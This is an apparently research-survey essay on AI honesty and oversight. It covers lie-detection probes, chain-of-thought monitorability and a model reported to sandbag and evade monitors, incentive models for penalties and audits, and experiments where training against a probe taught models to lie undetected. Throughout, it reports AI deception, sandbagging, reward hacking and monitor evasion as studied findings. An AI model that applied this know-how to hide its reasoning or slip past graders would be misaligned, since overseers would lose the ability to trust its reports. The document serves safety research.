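Li and colleagues also moved the activations of the flagged runs towards the honest pattern. This made 121 of the 216 deceptive runs honest, which suggests that the activations help cause the behaviour. It also made 13 of the 48 honest runs deceptive. Li and colleagues labelled runs by what the agent did, so their detector predicts behaviour and can't establish intent. A score from seven steps before a false report may show that the agent is in a state that often leads to false reports, but hasn't yet decided anything.

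### When a model believes its own error

A lie detector tests whether a model's statement conflicts with what it believes, in whatever sense a model has beliefs. Even a perfect probe for lies would therefore pass an agent that honestly repeats a wrong number from faulty test software. It would flag a report that the agent believed to be false, even if the report happened to be true. Hollinsworth and colleagues also exclude true but misleading statements, so a probe that worked as intended would not flag an agent for reporting only its best run.

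Belief can also vary with the role a model is playing. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with non-paying users. Their probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers, with a 2% false-alarm rate. When the model denied the same goal to non-paying users, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials, which matches the false-alarm rate and is no better than chance. They suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in this role. A developer who tested the model only as a non-paying user would therefore find no sign of the behaviour.

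von Klinski and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by defining a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says in its default role as a helpful assistant. By their definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies about the shape of the earth, and their probe mostly detects it. This suits a developer who wants to protect users from false statements, but it would also flag harmless fiction.

Rewarding a model for passing a probe, or for reasoning that a monitor approves of, can make these signals less reliable evidence of honesty, because the model may learn to avoid detection without becoming more honest.

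### Reasoning that a model has to write down

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the chain of thought a model writes before it answers has to carry real information when the task is too hard to do without it. On easier tasks, the chain of thought could have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

Their argument depends on the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. Information passes through a transformer's layers from first to last. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it as text and then processes that text. A long chain of steps that each depend on the one before therefore has to pass through the written reasoning.

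Suppose a model has 60 layers, each able to carry out one step, and a task needs 500 steps in sequence. The model needs at least nine passes through its layers, so it has to write down an intermediate result at least eight times. Training can't remove this requirement while the design stays the same, although it can teach shortcuts that need fewer steps.

Eight short notes might be enough for the calculation, and they needn't mention the model's aims. The design also doesn't require the notes to be in readable English. Korbak and colleagues attribute readability to habits that models learn from human text, and warn that further training could erode it.

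*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) states the gap formally. Write $P$ for the prompt, $R$ for the reasoning, $A$ for the output, and $F$ for the fact about the output that a monitor wants to know, such as whether it is deceptive. The information that the reasoning carries about the output then splits into two parts:

$$I(R;A\mid P)=I(R;F\mid P)+I(R;A\mid F,P),$$

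where each $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another, given what follows the bar. If the model needs its reasoning, the left side is above zero. But all of that information could be in the last term, which covers everything about the output except the fact the monitor wants. An agent's notes might reveal every line of the program it is about to write, and nothing about whether it will report the test results honestly.

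The experimental evidence is also mixed. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) describes two earlier experiments in which models needed their reasoning and monitors performed almost perfectly, but it also shows monitoring failing in other cases where the reasoning was necessary. In Cooney and colleagues' tests, a model that judged the trained liars' written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, well above that of the probes. This comparison favours written reasoning because the researchers had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

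### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to Forkast, OpenAI's measure of that control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes escaped detection in sabotage tasks.

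OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues' argument would predict this. However, The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that monitorability was lower "across most output token lengths", so the decline affects more than short answers. Both findings may be right, since a model can produce long reasoning for a task that doesn't need it.

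OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. If the monitors relied on written reasoning, some of that improvement could come from Astra revealing less in its reasoning.

A change of design can weaken the constraint. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, which sends activations through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes anything. If the 60-layer model looped four times, it could do 240 steps between words, and the 500-step task would need only two written notes instead of eight. The experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for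 readable reasoning.

Developers can look for this change by testing how much a model can do without writing anything, as Korbak and colleagues recommend. A success proves that the model doesn't need to write for that task, but a failure is less conclusive because a model that can do the task silently might still fail the test.

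## Penalties for detected falsehood

Many of a language model's statements have no hard-to-fake signal behind them, but a developer can still check some of these statements during training and penalize the false ones. This penalty puts the model's reports somewhere between cheap talk and verifiable disclosure.

### How often the grader has to catch a lie

Suppose an honest answer earns the model nothing. A lie earns 1 point if the grader misses it and loses $F$ points if the grader catches it. If the grader catches lies with probability $q$, a lie earns on average

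$$(1-q)-qF,$$

so lying stops paying once $q$ reaches $1/(1+F)$. With a fine of 4 points, the grader has to catch one lie in five. With a fine of 1 point, it has to catch half.

False alarms raise this threshold. If the grader also fines honest answers with probability $r$, an honest answer loses $rF$ points on average, and lying stops paying only at

$$q=\frac{1+rF}{1+F}.$$

With a fine of 4 points and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.28.

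A developer might raise the fine so that she can check less. At $F=20$, with the same false alarm rate, the grader needs to catch only 14% of lies. But each honest answer then loses 2 points on average, so a model that can decline to answer without penalty does best by always declining. The required catch rate also never falls below the false alarm rate $r$, so no fine is large enough to deter lying if the grader flags honest answers as often as it flags lies.

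The formula assumes that the grader is equally likely to catch every lie. Suppose the penalty is 4 points, and the grader catches 50% of invented test results and 10% of invented citations. If the two are equally common, it catches 30% of lies overall, which would be enough if that rate applied to every lie. But an invented test result loses 1.5 points on average, while an invented citation gains 0.5, so training would make invented citations more common. The developer therefore has to apply the threshold to the kind of lie that her grader is worst at catching.

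Models can respond to incentives in a prompt even without further training. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* reports that 18 models playing simple games generally misreported their moves more often when it could help them. Those games had no fines. In MixTalk, which does have fines, one model lied much more once the researchers removed both the checks and the charge for making claims.

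### A cost that grows with the lie

A flat fine is the same for claiming "eight tests passed" as for claiming "ten tests passed" when only seven did. In Kartik's model, the loss from lying grows with the distance between the claim and the truth. A checker could create this pattern by catching misreports at a fixed rate and fining large ones much more heavily than small ones.

In his main example, a program's quality $t$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent claims a quality of $m$, the user forms an estimate $a$, and the agent's payoff is

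$$-(a-t-b)^2-k(m-t)^2.$$

Under the first term alone, the agent does best when the estimate is $b$ too high. The second term is the penalty for lying, and $k$ sets its strength. If a grader checks one claim in five and imposes a penalty of five times the squared error, then $k=1$.

Suppose $b=0.1$ and $k=1$. An agent with a quality of 0.5 claims 0.6. The user expects an exaggeration of 0.1, so she correctly estimates 0.5. The agent's claim hasn't fooled her, but the agent would do worse by telling the truth:

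| Claim | User's estimate | Loss from the estimate | Lying cost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Each agent could get a higher estimate by imitating a slightly better one, and in equilibrium the extra lying cost exactly cancels that gain. If $m(t)$ is the claim that an agent of quality $t$ makes, this requires

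$$m'(t)=\frac{b}{k\,(m(t)-t)}.$$

The agent with the worst program doesn't exaggerate. As program quality rises, exaggeration grows, then levels off near $b/k$. Biernaskie and colleagues' equation for exaggerated animal traits has the same form.

This pattern can't continue to the top of the scale. To stand out, each agent has to claim more than every agent below it, but no claim can exceed 1. The best agents therefore all claim a perfect score, and the user can't tell them apart. Applying Kartik's formulas with $b=0.1$ gives these results:

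| Strength of lying cost, $k$ | Exaggeration just below the top group | Agents that claim a perfect score | User's estimate for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 38% | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 14% | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 4% | 0.98 |

As $k$ grows without limit, claims approach the truth and the top group shrinks to nothing. As $k$ approaches zero, almost every agent claims a perfect score, so the user learns nothing from the score itself, and agents can differ only in their wording, as in cheap talk. At $b=0.1$, the wording can separate agents into at most two groups, and if $b$ is above 0.25, the user learns nothing.

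Kartik also lets the agent stay silent or give a range, with no penalty if the range contains the truth. If the user assumes the lowest quality in the range, neither option helps the agent, so the same equilibrium still holds. When the penalty for lying is very high, the outcome is close to the full disclosure that Grossman and Milgrom predicted.

The exaggeration depends partly on the shape of the cost. A squared cost is almost zero for a tiny lie, so a little exaggeration always pays. A developer could instead charge in proportion to the size of the lie, which Kartik's assumptions exclude. Suppose the user takes claims at face value, $b=0.1$, and the expected charge is 0.2 per unit of exaggeration. An agent that exaggerates by $d$ then has a total loss of

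$$(0.1-d)^2+0.2d=0.01+d^2,$$

which is lowest at $d=0$. The agent reports the exact truth, and the user is right to believe it. If the grader checks one claim in five, the fine has to be 1 point per unit.

### Readers who believe inflated claims

A user who knows how much agents exaggerate can correct for it, but other users may take the number literally. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) studies a sender who faces both kinds of reader, such as a financial analyst whose recommendations reach experienced and naive investors.

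Suppose an agent reports how many bugs it has fixed, and there is no upper limit on the number it can report. It faces no fine for lying, and it wants the average estimate among its users to be one bug too high. One user in five believes whatever it reports. In equilibrium, an agent that has fixed seven bugs reports twelve. The credulous users estimate twelve, the others subtract five and estimate seven, and the average is eight.

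If a share $\lambda$ of users is credulous, the agent gets exactly the average estimate it wants by adding $b/\lambda$ to the true number, even though most users know the truth. A higher claim would make the credulous users push the average too high. Each type of agent can make a different claim because the scale has no top. With ten tests, they would run out of numbers, as in the earlier model.

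Warning users can therefore increase the error of those who ignore the warning. If a warning cuts the share of credulous users from one in five to one in ten, the agent reports seventeen bugs instead of twelve. The users who heeded the warning now estimate correctly, but the error of those who didn't doubles from five to ten. This happens only if the agent adjusts its reports to its audience, as it might if a developer keeps retraining it on user ratings.

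Kartik and colleagues see this as a reason for regulators to separate a bank's analysts from its investment bankers. The separation would protect naive investors without affecting experienced ones, who can already decode the recommendations. The equivalent for a language model is to stop rewarding it for high estimates, which removes the incentive to inflate its reports.

### When better detection doesn't help the reader

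A detector can also help users directly by flagging some false claims as they read. *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) finds that if the interests of sender and receiver partly agree, the sender may reveal everything even when the receiver has less than a 50% chance of detecting a lie.

The outlook for honesty is worse when the sender wants the same decision whatever the truth. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, Min and Ederer (2025) analyse a sender who commits to a reporting rule before learning the facts. Flagging a message as a lie changes what the receiver believes, but the sender is not fined for it.

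In an example of their model, 100 programs are sound and 200 are faulty. The user deploys a program if she thinks it is at least as likely to be sound as faulty, and the agent wants her to deploy every one. Without a detector, the agent calls all 100 sound programs sound, along with 100 of the faulty ones. A program that it calls sound then has a 50% chance of being sound, so she deploys it.

Now suppose a detector flags a quarter of the lies. If the agent didn't change its reports, only 75 faulty programs would get through, and the user would be better off. But an unflagged claim would then be more credible than it needs to be, so the agent can afford to lie about more programs:

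| Lies the detector flags | Faulty programs the agent calls sound | Number of these flagged | Faulty programs the user deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 133 | 33 | 100 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 75% | 187 | 140 | 60 |

The user gains nothing from the detector unless it flags more than half of all lies. Up to that rate, she makes the right decision about 200 of the 300 programs, which she could also do by rejecting them all. If the detector flags 75% of lies, she makes the right decision about 240.

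Above 50%, the agent also lies about sound programs. At 75%, it calls 53 of the 100 sound programs faulty. If the detector flags such a claim, the user knows that the program is sound and deploys it. These lies offset some of the detector's improvement, because the user also deploys programs when a "faulty" claim goes unflagged. If the agent had called every program sound, the user would have deployed 50 faulty ones instead of 60.

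Penalizing flagged lies would change these results. If the agent gained 1 point for each deployment and lost 4 for each flagged lie, it would no longer gain from lying once the detector flagged a fifth of its lies. A warning label that doesn't change the sender's payoff can leave the reader no better off, even when every label is accurate.

Min and Ederer find other cases in which better detection doesn't help the reader:

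- The sender can be vague. If the agent may say "this program is either sound or faulty", it can say this about all the sound programs and half of the faulty ones, and call the rest faulty. It never lies, so even a perfect detector is useless.
- The facts have more than two possible values. A flag then proves that a claim is false without revealing which alternative is true, and the sender can plan its lies so that detection makes no difference at any accuracy.
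- The sender keeps to its announced rule only some of the time. Suppose it has to follow the rule in one case in three. As detection improves to 25%, the number of right decisions rises from 200 to 225, then drops back to 200 and stays there until detection passes 50%.

In the third case, the user doesn't trust an unflagged "sound" when detection is weak. The agent's best strategy is then to call sound programs faulty and hope the lie is flagged, since a flag helps the agent. At a detection rate of 25%, an unflagged "sound" becomes credible, and the agent goes back to calling faulty programs sound. A trained model seems unlikely to follow this strategy exactly, since it would first have to learn to lie in the hope of being caught.

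These results depend on the sender's ability to commit. Min and Ederer contrast them with a 2018 model by Dziuda and Salas, in which the sender makes no commitment and detection does reduce lying. A company that fixes its model's reporting behaviour before release is closer to a sender who commits. Min and Ederer also cite a 2020 study in which Nyhan and colleagues found that fact-checks barely affected how people rated political candidates. This finding fits their model, but it would also occur if voters cared little about accuracy.

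If checking takes effort, the user also has to choose what to check. Sadakane and Tam (2022), in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, find that in the receiver's best equilibrium, senders fall into three groups. Senders with the best news make precise, true claims. Those with the worst news copy them, so the receiver inspects precise claims at random. Senders in the middle make a vague claim that the receiver never inspects. A user following this pattern would spot-check reports that ten out of ten tests passed, but not reports that about half passed.

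### Training against a lie detector

In these models, the chance of detecting a lie is fixed. But a real detector tends to miss some kinds of lie more than others, and training can favour the kinds it misses. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested when this happens.

One dataset contains 65,000 examples in which an assistant has some background facts and a user asks about one of them. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. Each example includes a truthful reply and a deceptive one that contradicts the facts.

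Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the examples to train a probe on the model's activations, and the probe then helped label the rest. A truthful reply scored 1 point, a lie the probe flagged scored −1, and a lie it missed scored 2. These values represent a developer whose ordinary raters prefer a lie when they don't notice it, and who sends only flagged replies to more expensive reviewers. The points set the odds in each comparison, so an undetected lie beat the truth about 73% of the time.

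If the probe caught lies at random with probability $q$, a lie would be worth $2-3q$ points on average. Honesty would then pay as soon as the probe caught more than a third of lies. In the experiment, one training method needed a detection rate of more than about 70% to produce a mostly honest model. These are three of the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model:

| What the model learned from | Lies the probe caught at labelling | Deceptive replies after training |
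|---|---|---|
| Scores on its own replies | 57% | 93% |
| Scores on its own replies | 95% | 8% |
| Fixed pairs of replies | 82% | 15% |

The simple condition fails here because a probe gives the same reply the same score every time, rather than catching lies at random, so a model can learn which lies get through. After training with the 57% probe, which had caught more than half of the original lies, nearly all of the model's replies were lies, and almost all of those lies scored below the alarm threshold.

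Cundy and Gleave found that whether training led to honesty or evasion depended on three things, including the detection rate and how much the model could explore. In GRPO, the first method in the table, the model writes several replies to each question and training reinforces the ones that score best, so the model can discover what gets past the probe. In DPO, the other method, the model learns only from existing pairs. DPO models gave deceptive replies less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates, and the share rose gradually as detection got worse.

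The third factor was a penalty for drifting from the model's starting behaviour. When the probe detected about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception in GRPO models close to zero. With a weak penalty, about 90% of replies were undetected lies, and those replies also became repetitive and formulaic. The penalty mattered much less when the probe detected about 90% of lies.

The paper recommends using detectors that catch more than 90% of the relevant lies, training on fixed pairs, keeping a strong penalty for drift, and keeping another monitor out of training. This extra monitor seems worthwhile even when the first detector has failed. After training with the 57% probe, many of the model's lies still scored higher than truthful replies, so a stricter alarm threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms.

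A detection rate of 90% may be hard to reach. The earlier probe that Cooney and colleagues re-examined caught about 73% of deceptive replies. GRPO models turned deceptive here at close to that detection rate, although the two tests used different data.

The experiment also had limits that could matter for larger systems. It used one dataset, simulated raters, and models that had at most eight billion parameters and had already been trained for honesty. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend with model size. They expect probes to work better on larger models, but they also expect those models to learn evasion from fewer examples. They doubt that leading developers could keep the penalty for drift as strong as in the experiment. Giving GRPO a more accurate scoring model generally made deception worse, because the scores then gave more precise information about which lies the probe missed.

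The test also counted a reply as deceptive only if it contradicted the background facts. A reply to the financial officer that described last month's growth but left out the incident would have passed, so even the most honest models in the experiment might mislead by omission.

### Rewarding an admission

A penalty can apply only to lies that a grader detects. A developer can also ask the model for a separate report on whether its answer broke any rules, and reward the model if that report is accurate. In December 2025, OpenAI worked on a version of this method, which it called confessions.

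Suppose an agent has already earned 1 point by lying in its main answer. Its separate report on whether it lied earns another point unless the grader finds the report false, and the grader exposes a false denial with probability $s$. An admission always earns the point, while a denial earns $1-s$ on average, so the agent does better by admitting the lie even if the grader rarely exposes denials. By contrast, a 1-point penalty for lying in the main answer deters the lie only if the grader catches at least half of all lies.

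This works only if the admission doesn't affect the score for the main answer. If the grader takes back the first point whenever the agent admits the lie or is caught, an agent that admits lying keeps 1 point. An agent that denies it gets $2(1-s)$ on average, so admitting scores higher only if the grader exposes more than half of false denials. The developer then needs to catch as many lies as she would with the fine.

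Keeping the scores separate doesn't discourage the original lie. An agent that lies and admits it earns 2 points, while one that answers honestly and truthfully reports no misconduct earns 1, so training would still favour the lie. The developer can, however, use the admission to warn the user or to repair a task that rewards cheating, such as one with a faulty test.

A trainer can combine penalties for lying with protection for admissions by penalizing lies that the grader finds independently and never penalizing a lie because the model admitted it. Admitting a lie then adds no risk for the model, while lying still carries an expected penalty. The trainer has to keep to this rule in later rounds of training, because punishing past admissions would teach the model to deny its lies.

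The reward also has to be for accuracy rather than for admitting something. If an admission earned more than an accurate report of no misconduct, the agent would gain by breaking a rule and admitting it, or by inventing a fault. Specific admissions help prevent this because they are easy to check. A grader can check "I changed the expected value in the fourth test" by looking only at that test, but to confirm "I changed nothing" it would have to compare every file with the original.

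## Whether honesty extends beyond what can be checked

Penalties for lying and rewards for admitting it depend on a grader that can find out the truth, but most of what a language model writes goes unchecked. Sometimes the grader could check a claim but lacks the time. If an agent writes "I ran the tests on the final version", a log would show whether it did. Other claims have no practical check. If the agent writes "this design will be the easiest to maintain", a grader would have to build the alternatives and maintain them all for years to find out.

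The boundary between claims that can be checked and claims that can't may move. Friedl and colleagues call a fact latent for someone who can't observe it directly, and give the planet Neptune as an example. Astronomers had inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but nobody observed it until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846. Better tools can likewise turn an uncheckable claim into one that a grader could check but usually doesn't. Debate between models is meant to do this for long arguments.

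### What random audits can do

Suppose an agent's report contains 20 claims, and each undetected lie gains it 1 point. After the agent has finished writing, the grader picks one claim at random and checks it perfectly. Each lie has a 1 in 20 chance of being caught, so a fine of more than 19 points makes lying unprofitable in any of the claims. If one claim cannot be checked, the grader never catches a lie there, even when it picks that claim, so no fine can make lying there unprofitable.

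The audits must also be unpredictable. If the grader audits only the ten claims about tests, training will favour true claims about tests but whatever scores best in the other ten, whether or not it is true.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) gives a formula for the fine. A cheap checker awards $a$ points to each response it accepts, and a reliable verifier audits each accepted response with probability $p$. If the developer wants a cheating response to earn $c$ on average, a response caught cheating should receive

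$$a+\frac{c-a}{p}.$$

With $a=1$, $c=0$ and $p=\tfrac14$, the score for a cheating response that is caught is −3. On average, three in four cheating responses escape and earn 1 point each, and the fourth loses 3. The average score is zero, the same as if the verifier audited everything.

In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the ordinary checker covered only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so copying it earned the full reward. Ordinary training raised the reward while correctness fell. With random audits of accepted answers, correct answers became more common and copied hints rarer, even when only a quarter were audited.

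*Audit Where Hacks Pay* assumes that the second verifier is reliable and that its errors don't depend on how the model behaves. No such verifier exists for a claim that nobody can check, so random audits can't keep a model honest about those claims.

Training a model on checked claims might make its uncheckable claims more honest, make them less honest, or have no effect on them, and there is a serious argument for each possibility.

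### Where the incentive stops

The argument that honesty does not extend to uncheckable claims is based on how those claims are rewarded. If the true and false versions of a claim always earn the same score, the score does not train the model to prefer the true one. If the grader scores uncheckable claims anyway, it has to judge them by how convincing they look, which rewards persuasiveness.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this with two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and was rewarded when a model of human judgement approved them. The other wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two simplest tests of each problem. The researchers, who knew the right answers, then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer and gave ten student programmers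 ten minutes to judge each program.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general user preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's, but only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote.

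When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the weak reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the models to mislead.

The models were small and are now old, and their training rewarded them only through weak checks. A developer could instead train a model on well-checked claims and leave the rest unscored. Training would then reward neither persuasiveness nor honesty about uncheckable claims, so the model's behaviour on them would depend on how it generalised from the checked ones.

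### Reporting the facts or what people would believe

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why this generalisation is hard to control. In their main example, a model guards a diamond that people can see only through a camera. People train the model by asking it whether the diamond is safe and marking its answers against the video.

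The model could learn to report what it has worked out about the diamond, which makes it a "direct translator". It could also become a "human simulator", a version of Friedl and colleagues' evaluation simulator that reports what a person watching the video would believe. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds that look identical on camera, the first and last rows of this table:

| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
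|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| A thief took the diamond in plain view | An empty stand | "Not safe" | "Not safe" |
| A thief hacked the camera and took the diamond | The diamond | "Not safe" | "Safe" |

If training covers only the first two rows, both models get full marks. Random audits by the same people wouldn't identify the honest model and could penalize it, because a person who audited the last row would see a diamond and mark "not safe" as wrong.

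Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this result. No training strategy that depends only on feedback about a model's behaviour can guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. They illustrate the problem with a model that answers questions about weather reports. The reports give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and the developers can reward correct answers about those. Sunshine affects the measurements but doesn't appear in the reports, so the reward can't depend on whether the model is right about it.

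The theorem is about certainty and doesn't estimate how often training would produce a human simulator. Honesty might be easier to learn because it doesn't require a model of the reader. But a model trained on human writing already predicts people's beliefs well, so simulating those beliefs may take little extra learning.

Feedback on a model's internal activations falls outside the theorem. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes of their activations could usually still recover the right answer. This is encouraging, but the researchers had instilled the errors themselves. Wen and colleagues found that a probing method worked almost perfectly on a model with deliberately instilled faults but did little better than chance on models that had learned to mislead through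 ordinary training.

### Honesty that carries over

A model that has reported its findings accurately on thousands of checked questions may also do so on questions that nobody can check. To be dishonest only on those, it would have to recognise them, and training may never have rewarded it for learning how.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit factual mistakes in their answers to simple questions, and tested whether this honesty spread to situations far from the training questions. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the models also became more willing to admit hidden objectives under adversarial questioning.

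A follow-up experiment used difficult questions that the model got wrong all ten times, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. It apparently believed those answers. The wider gain in honesty mostly disappeared when the researchers trained the model to say, correctly, that those answers were wrong. Much of the gain returned when they trained it to say its wrong answers were right and to reject the correct ones.

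The training therefore carried over mainly as a habit of reporting what the model believed. A developer who trains a model on answers from experts who know more than it does may teach it to repeat the experts instead. If she wants honesty to extend to questions that can't be checked, she should choose checked questions whose answers the model already knows.

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence, from a game in which listeners cannot check what the speaker says. Four agents face four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth most to an agent that has a room to itself, and an agent that enters the fourth, the "death room", loses a point. One agent knows which room that is. When the open model Qwen3.6-27B played the informed agent, 86% of 49 runs were deceptive, which includes staying silent while others headed for the death room. After honesty training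 on questions about the model's own statements, rather than on this game, 6% of runs were deceptive.

The trained model was honest even though it did worse. It got a food room to itself in 37% of runs, down from 80% before training. Part of this drop may be because the other agents could act on its warning before it had secured a room.

Dishonesty can spread too. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which had learned to cheat on coding tasks during training also misbehaved in unrelated ways, such as trying to sabotage code. So a faulty check can do harm well beyond the claims it covers.

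Better general performance doesn't seem to make models more honest. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on real requests from scientists, tagged between 6.4% and 68.2% of assessments for overclaiming, depending on the model. The rate was 9.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 32.6% for Claude Opus 5, though their average quality scores differed by only 0.16 points. The benchmark results can't show which differences in training caused this.

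Researchers can score a model's honesty only if they know the truth, and this limit on all of these tests would be hard to remove. The tests show that honesty extends to claims that training left unchecked, but not that it extends to claims nobody can check. A model that was honest only when someone knew the answer would pass them all. A developer can come closer to testing uncheckable claims by planting facts that the model has no reason to think the developer knows, and keeping questions about them out of training.

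### When rewards crowd out other work

Milgrom and Bengt Holmström published a contrary argument in 1991. If an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the rest. A teacher paid according to test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity, which the tests don't measure.

Suppose an agent has ten units of effort for each report. It spends $x$ units getting the test counts right, which the grader checks, and $y$ units looking for faults that no test covers. The value to the user is $\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}$, so she does best with five units on each. The agent's reward gives the test counts a weight of $w$, and it maximises

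$$w\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y},\qquad x+y=10,$$

which gives $x/y=w^2$.

| Weight on test counts, $w$ | Effort on test counts | Effort on other faults | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |

Each time the developer raises the weight, the test counts get better but the report as a whole gets worse. A larger budget helps, but at a weight of 2 the agent would need 25 units in total before it again spent five on other faults.

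The result depends on the two tasks competing for effort. If the agent has to read the same log for both, a stronger reward for accurate counts could also help it find faults. The argument also applies better to looking for faults than to reporting them honestly. Looking takes work, but once the agent has found a fault, reporting it takes no more effort than writing that it found none.

Research agents show the kind of gap this argument predicts. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents completed all the engineering, which a program can largely check, but the papers' original authors scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

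Kirgis and colleagues found no sign in the logs or code that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents also dropped their more marketable claims when the results didn't support them. But one agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap". That conclusion would be unsupported even if everything in the log were accurate.

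The study didn't look at how the model was trained, so crowding out is only one possible explanation. Research judgement may just be harder to learn. A shortage of model budget during the task is an unlikely cause, since both agents left more than half of theirs unspent. If rewards for checkable work did weaken the agents' judgement, they probably did so during training.

### Paying too much for proof

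Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found a more direct way for rewards on checkable claims to damage uncheckable ones. Their models had to decide whether a Python function was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which a program can confirm. It could also answer "correct", which no test can prove, and receive a smaller reward without any check.

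Let $r$ be the reward for a confirmed bug, $b$ the reward for "correct", and $p$ the chance that the model's proposed input really exposes a bug. On a buggy program, an honest attempt earns $pr$ on average and a bluff always earns $b$, so honesty pays when

$$\frac{pr}{b}>1.$$

One model started with $p=0.735$. If a confirmed bug earned 1 point and an answer of "correct" earned 0.9, the model would score higher by calling every program correct.

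After training at a ratio of 0.95, two code models gave the honest verdict on at most 3% of buggy programs. At a ratio of 2, they stayed honest about buggy programs and still called 79% and 78% of correct programs correct, close to their rates of 80% and 74% before training. At a ratio of 3, they caught 93% and 87% of buggy programs but called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct.

The extra reward made the model more likely to answer "buggy" even for programs with no bugs, because training that made this answer more likely for one program made it more likely for nearly all of them. Effort was not scarce here, unlike in the multitask argument, but the lesson for the developer is similar in that the reward for provable answers can be too high as well as too low.

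Bottman and Oblomkov also found that the order of rewards matters. On a logic task, they first rewarded only answers with valid proofs and then introduced the reward for bluffing. Three runs trained this way ended 78% to 82% honest, while three runs with the same final rewards from the start ended 20% to 47% honest. The early phase had made the model better at producing proofs, so honesty earned more reward than bluffing under settings that would otherwise have favoured bluffing.

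The models that learned to bluff on an easier version of the logic task still represented the right answer internally. A probe fitted before training still ranked the two kinds of problem well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But the activations had shifted, so at its original threshold the probe gave the bluffing answer on 55% to 98% of the problems where the model should have been honest. Setting a new threshold would require problems with known answers, which a developer doesn't have for uncheckable claims. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and each result for code comes from a single run.

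### False claims from unclear instructions

Some claims look dishonest because the model doesn't know what would make them true. Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, had the model GLM-5.2 play a text adventure and declare whether its quest was complete, unreachable or not yet decidable. The game software recorded the correct answer. Completing the quest won the game immediately, so any declaration that it was complete had to be false.

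Bronder then added one sentence explaining that the player completes the quest only by naming the target site together with its token, and that declaring the quest complete does nothing.

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Games with a false verdict | 18 of 59 | 0 of 58 |
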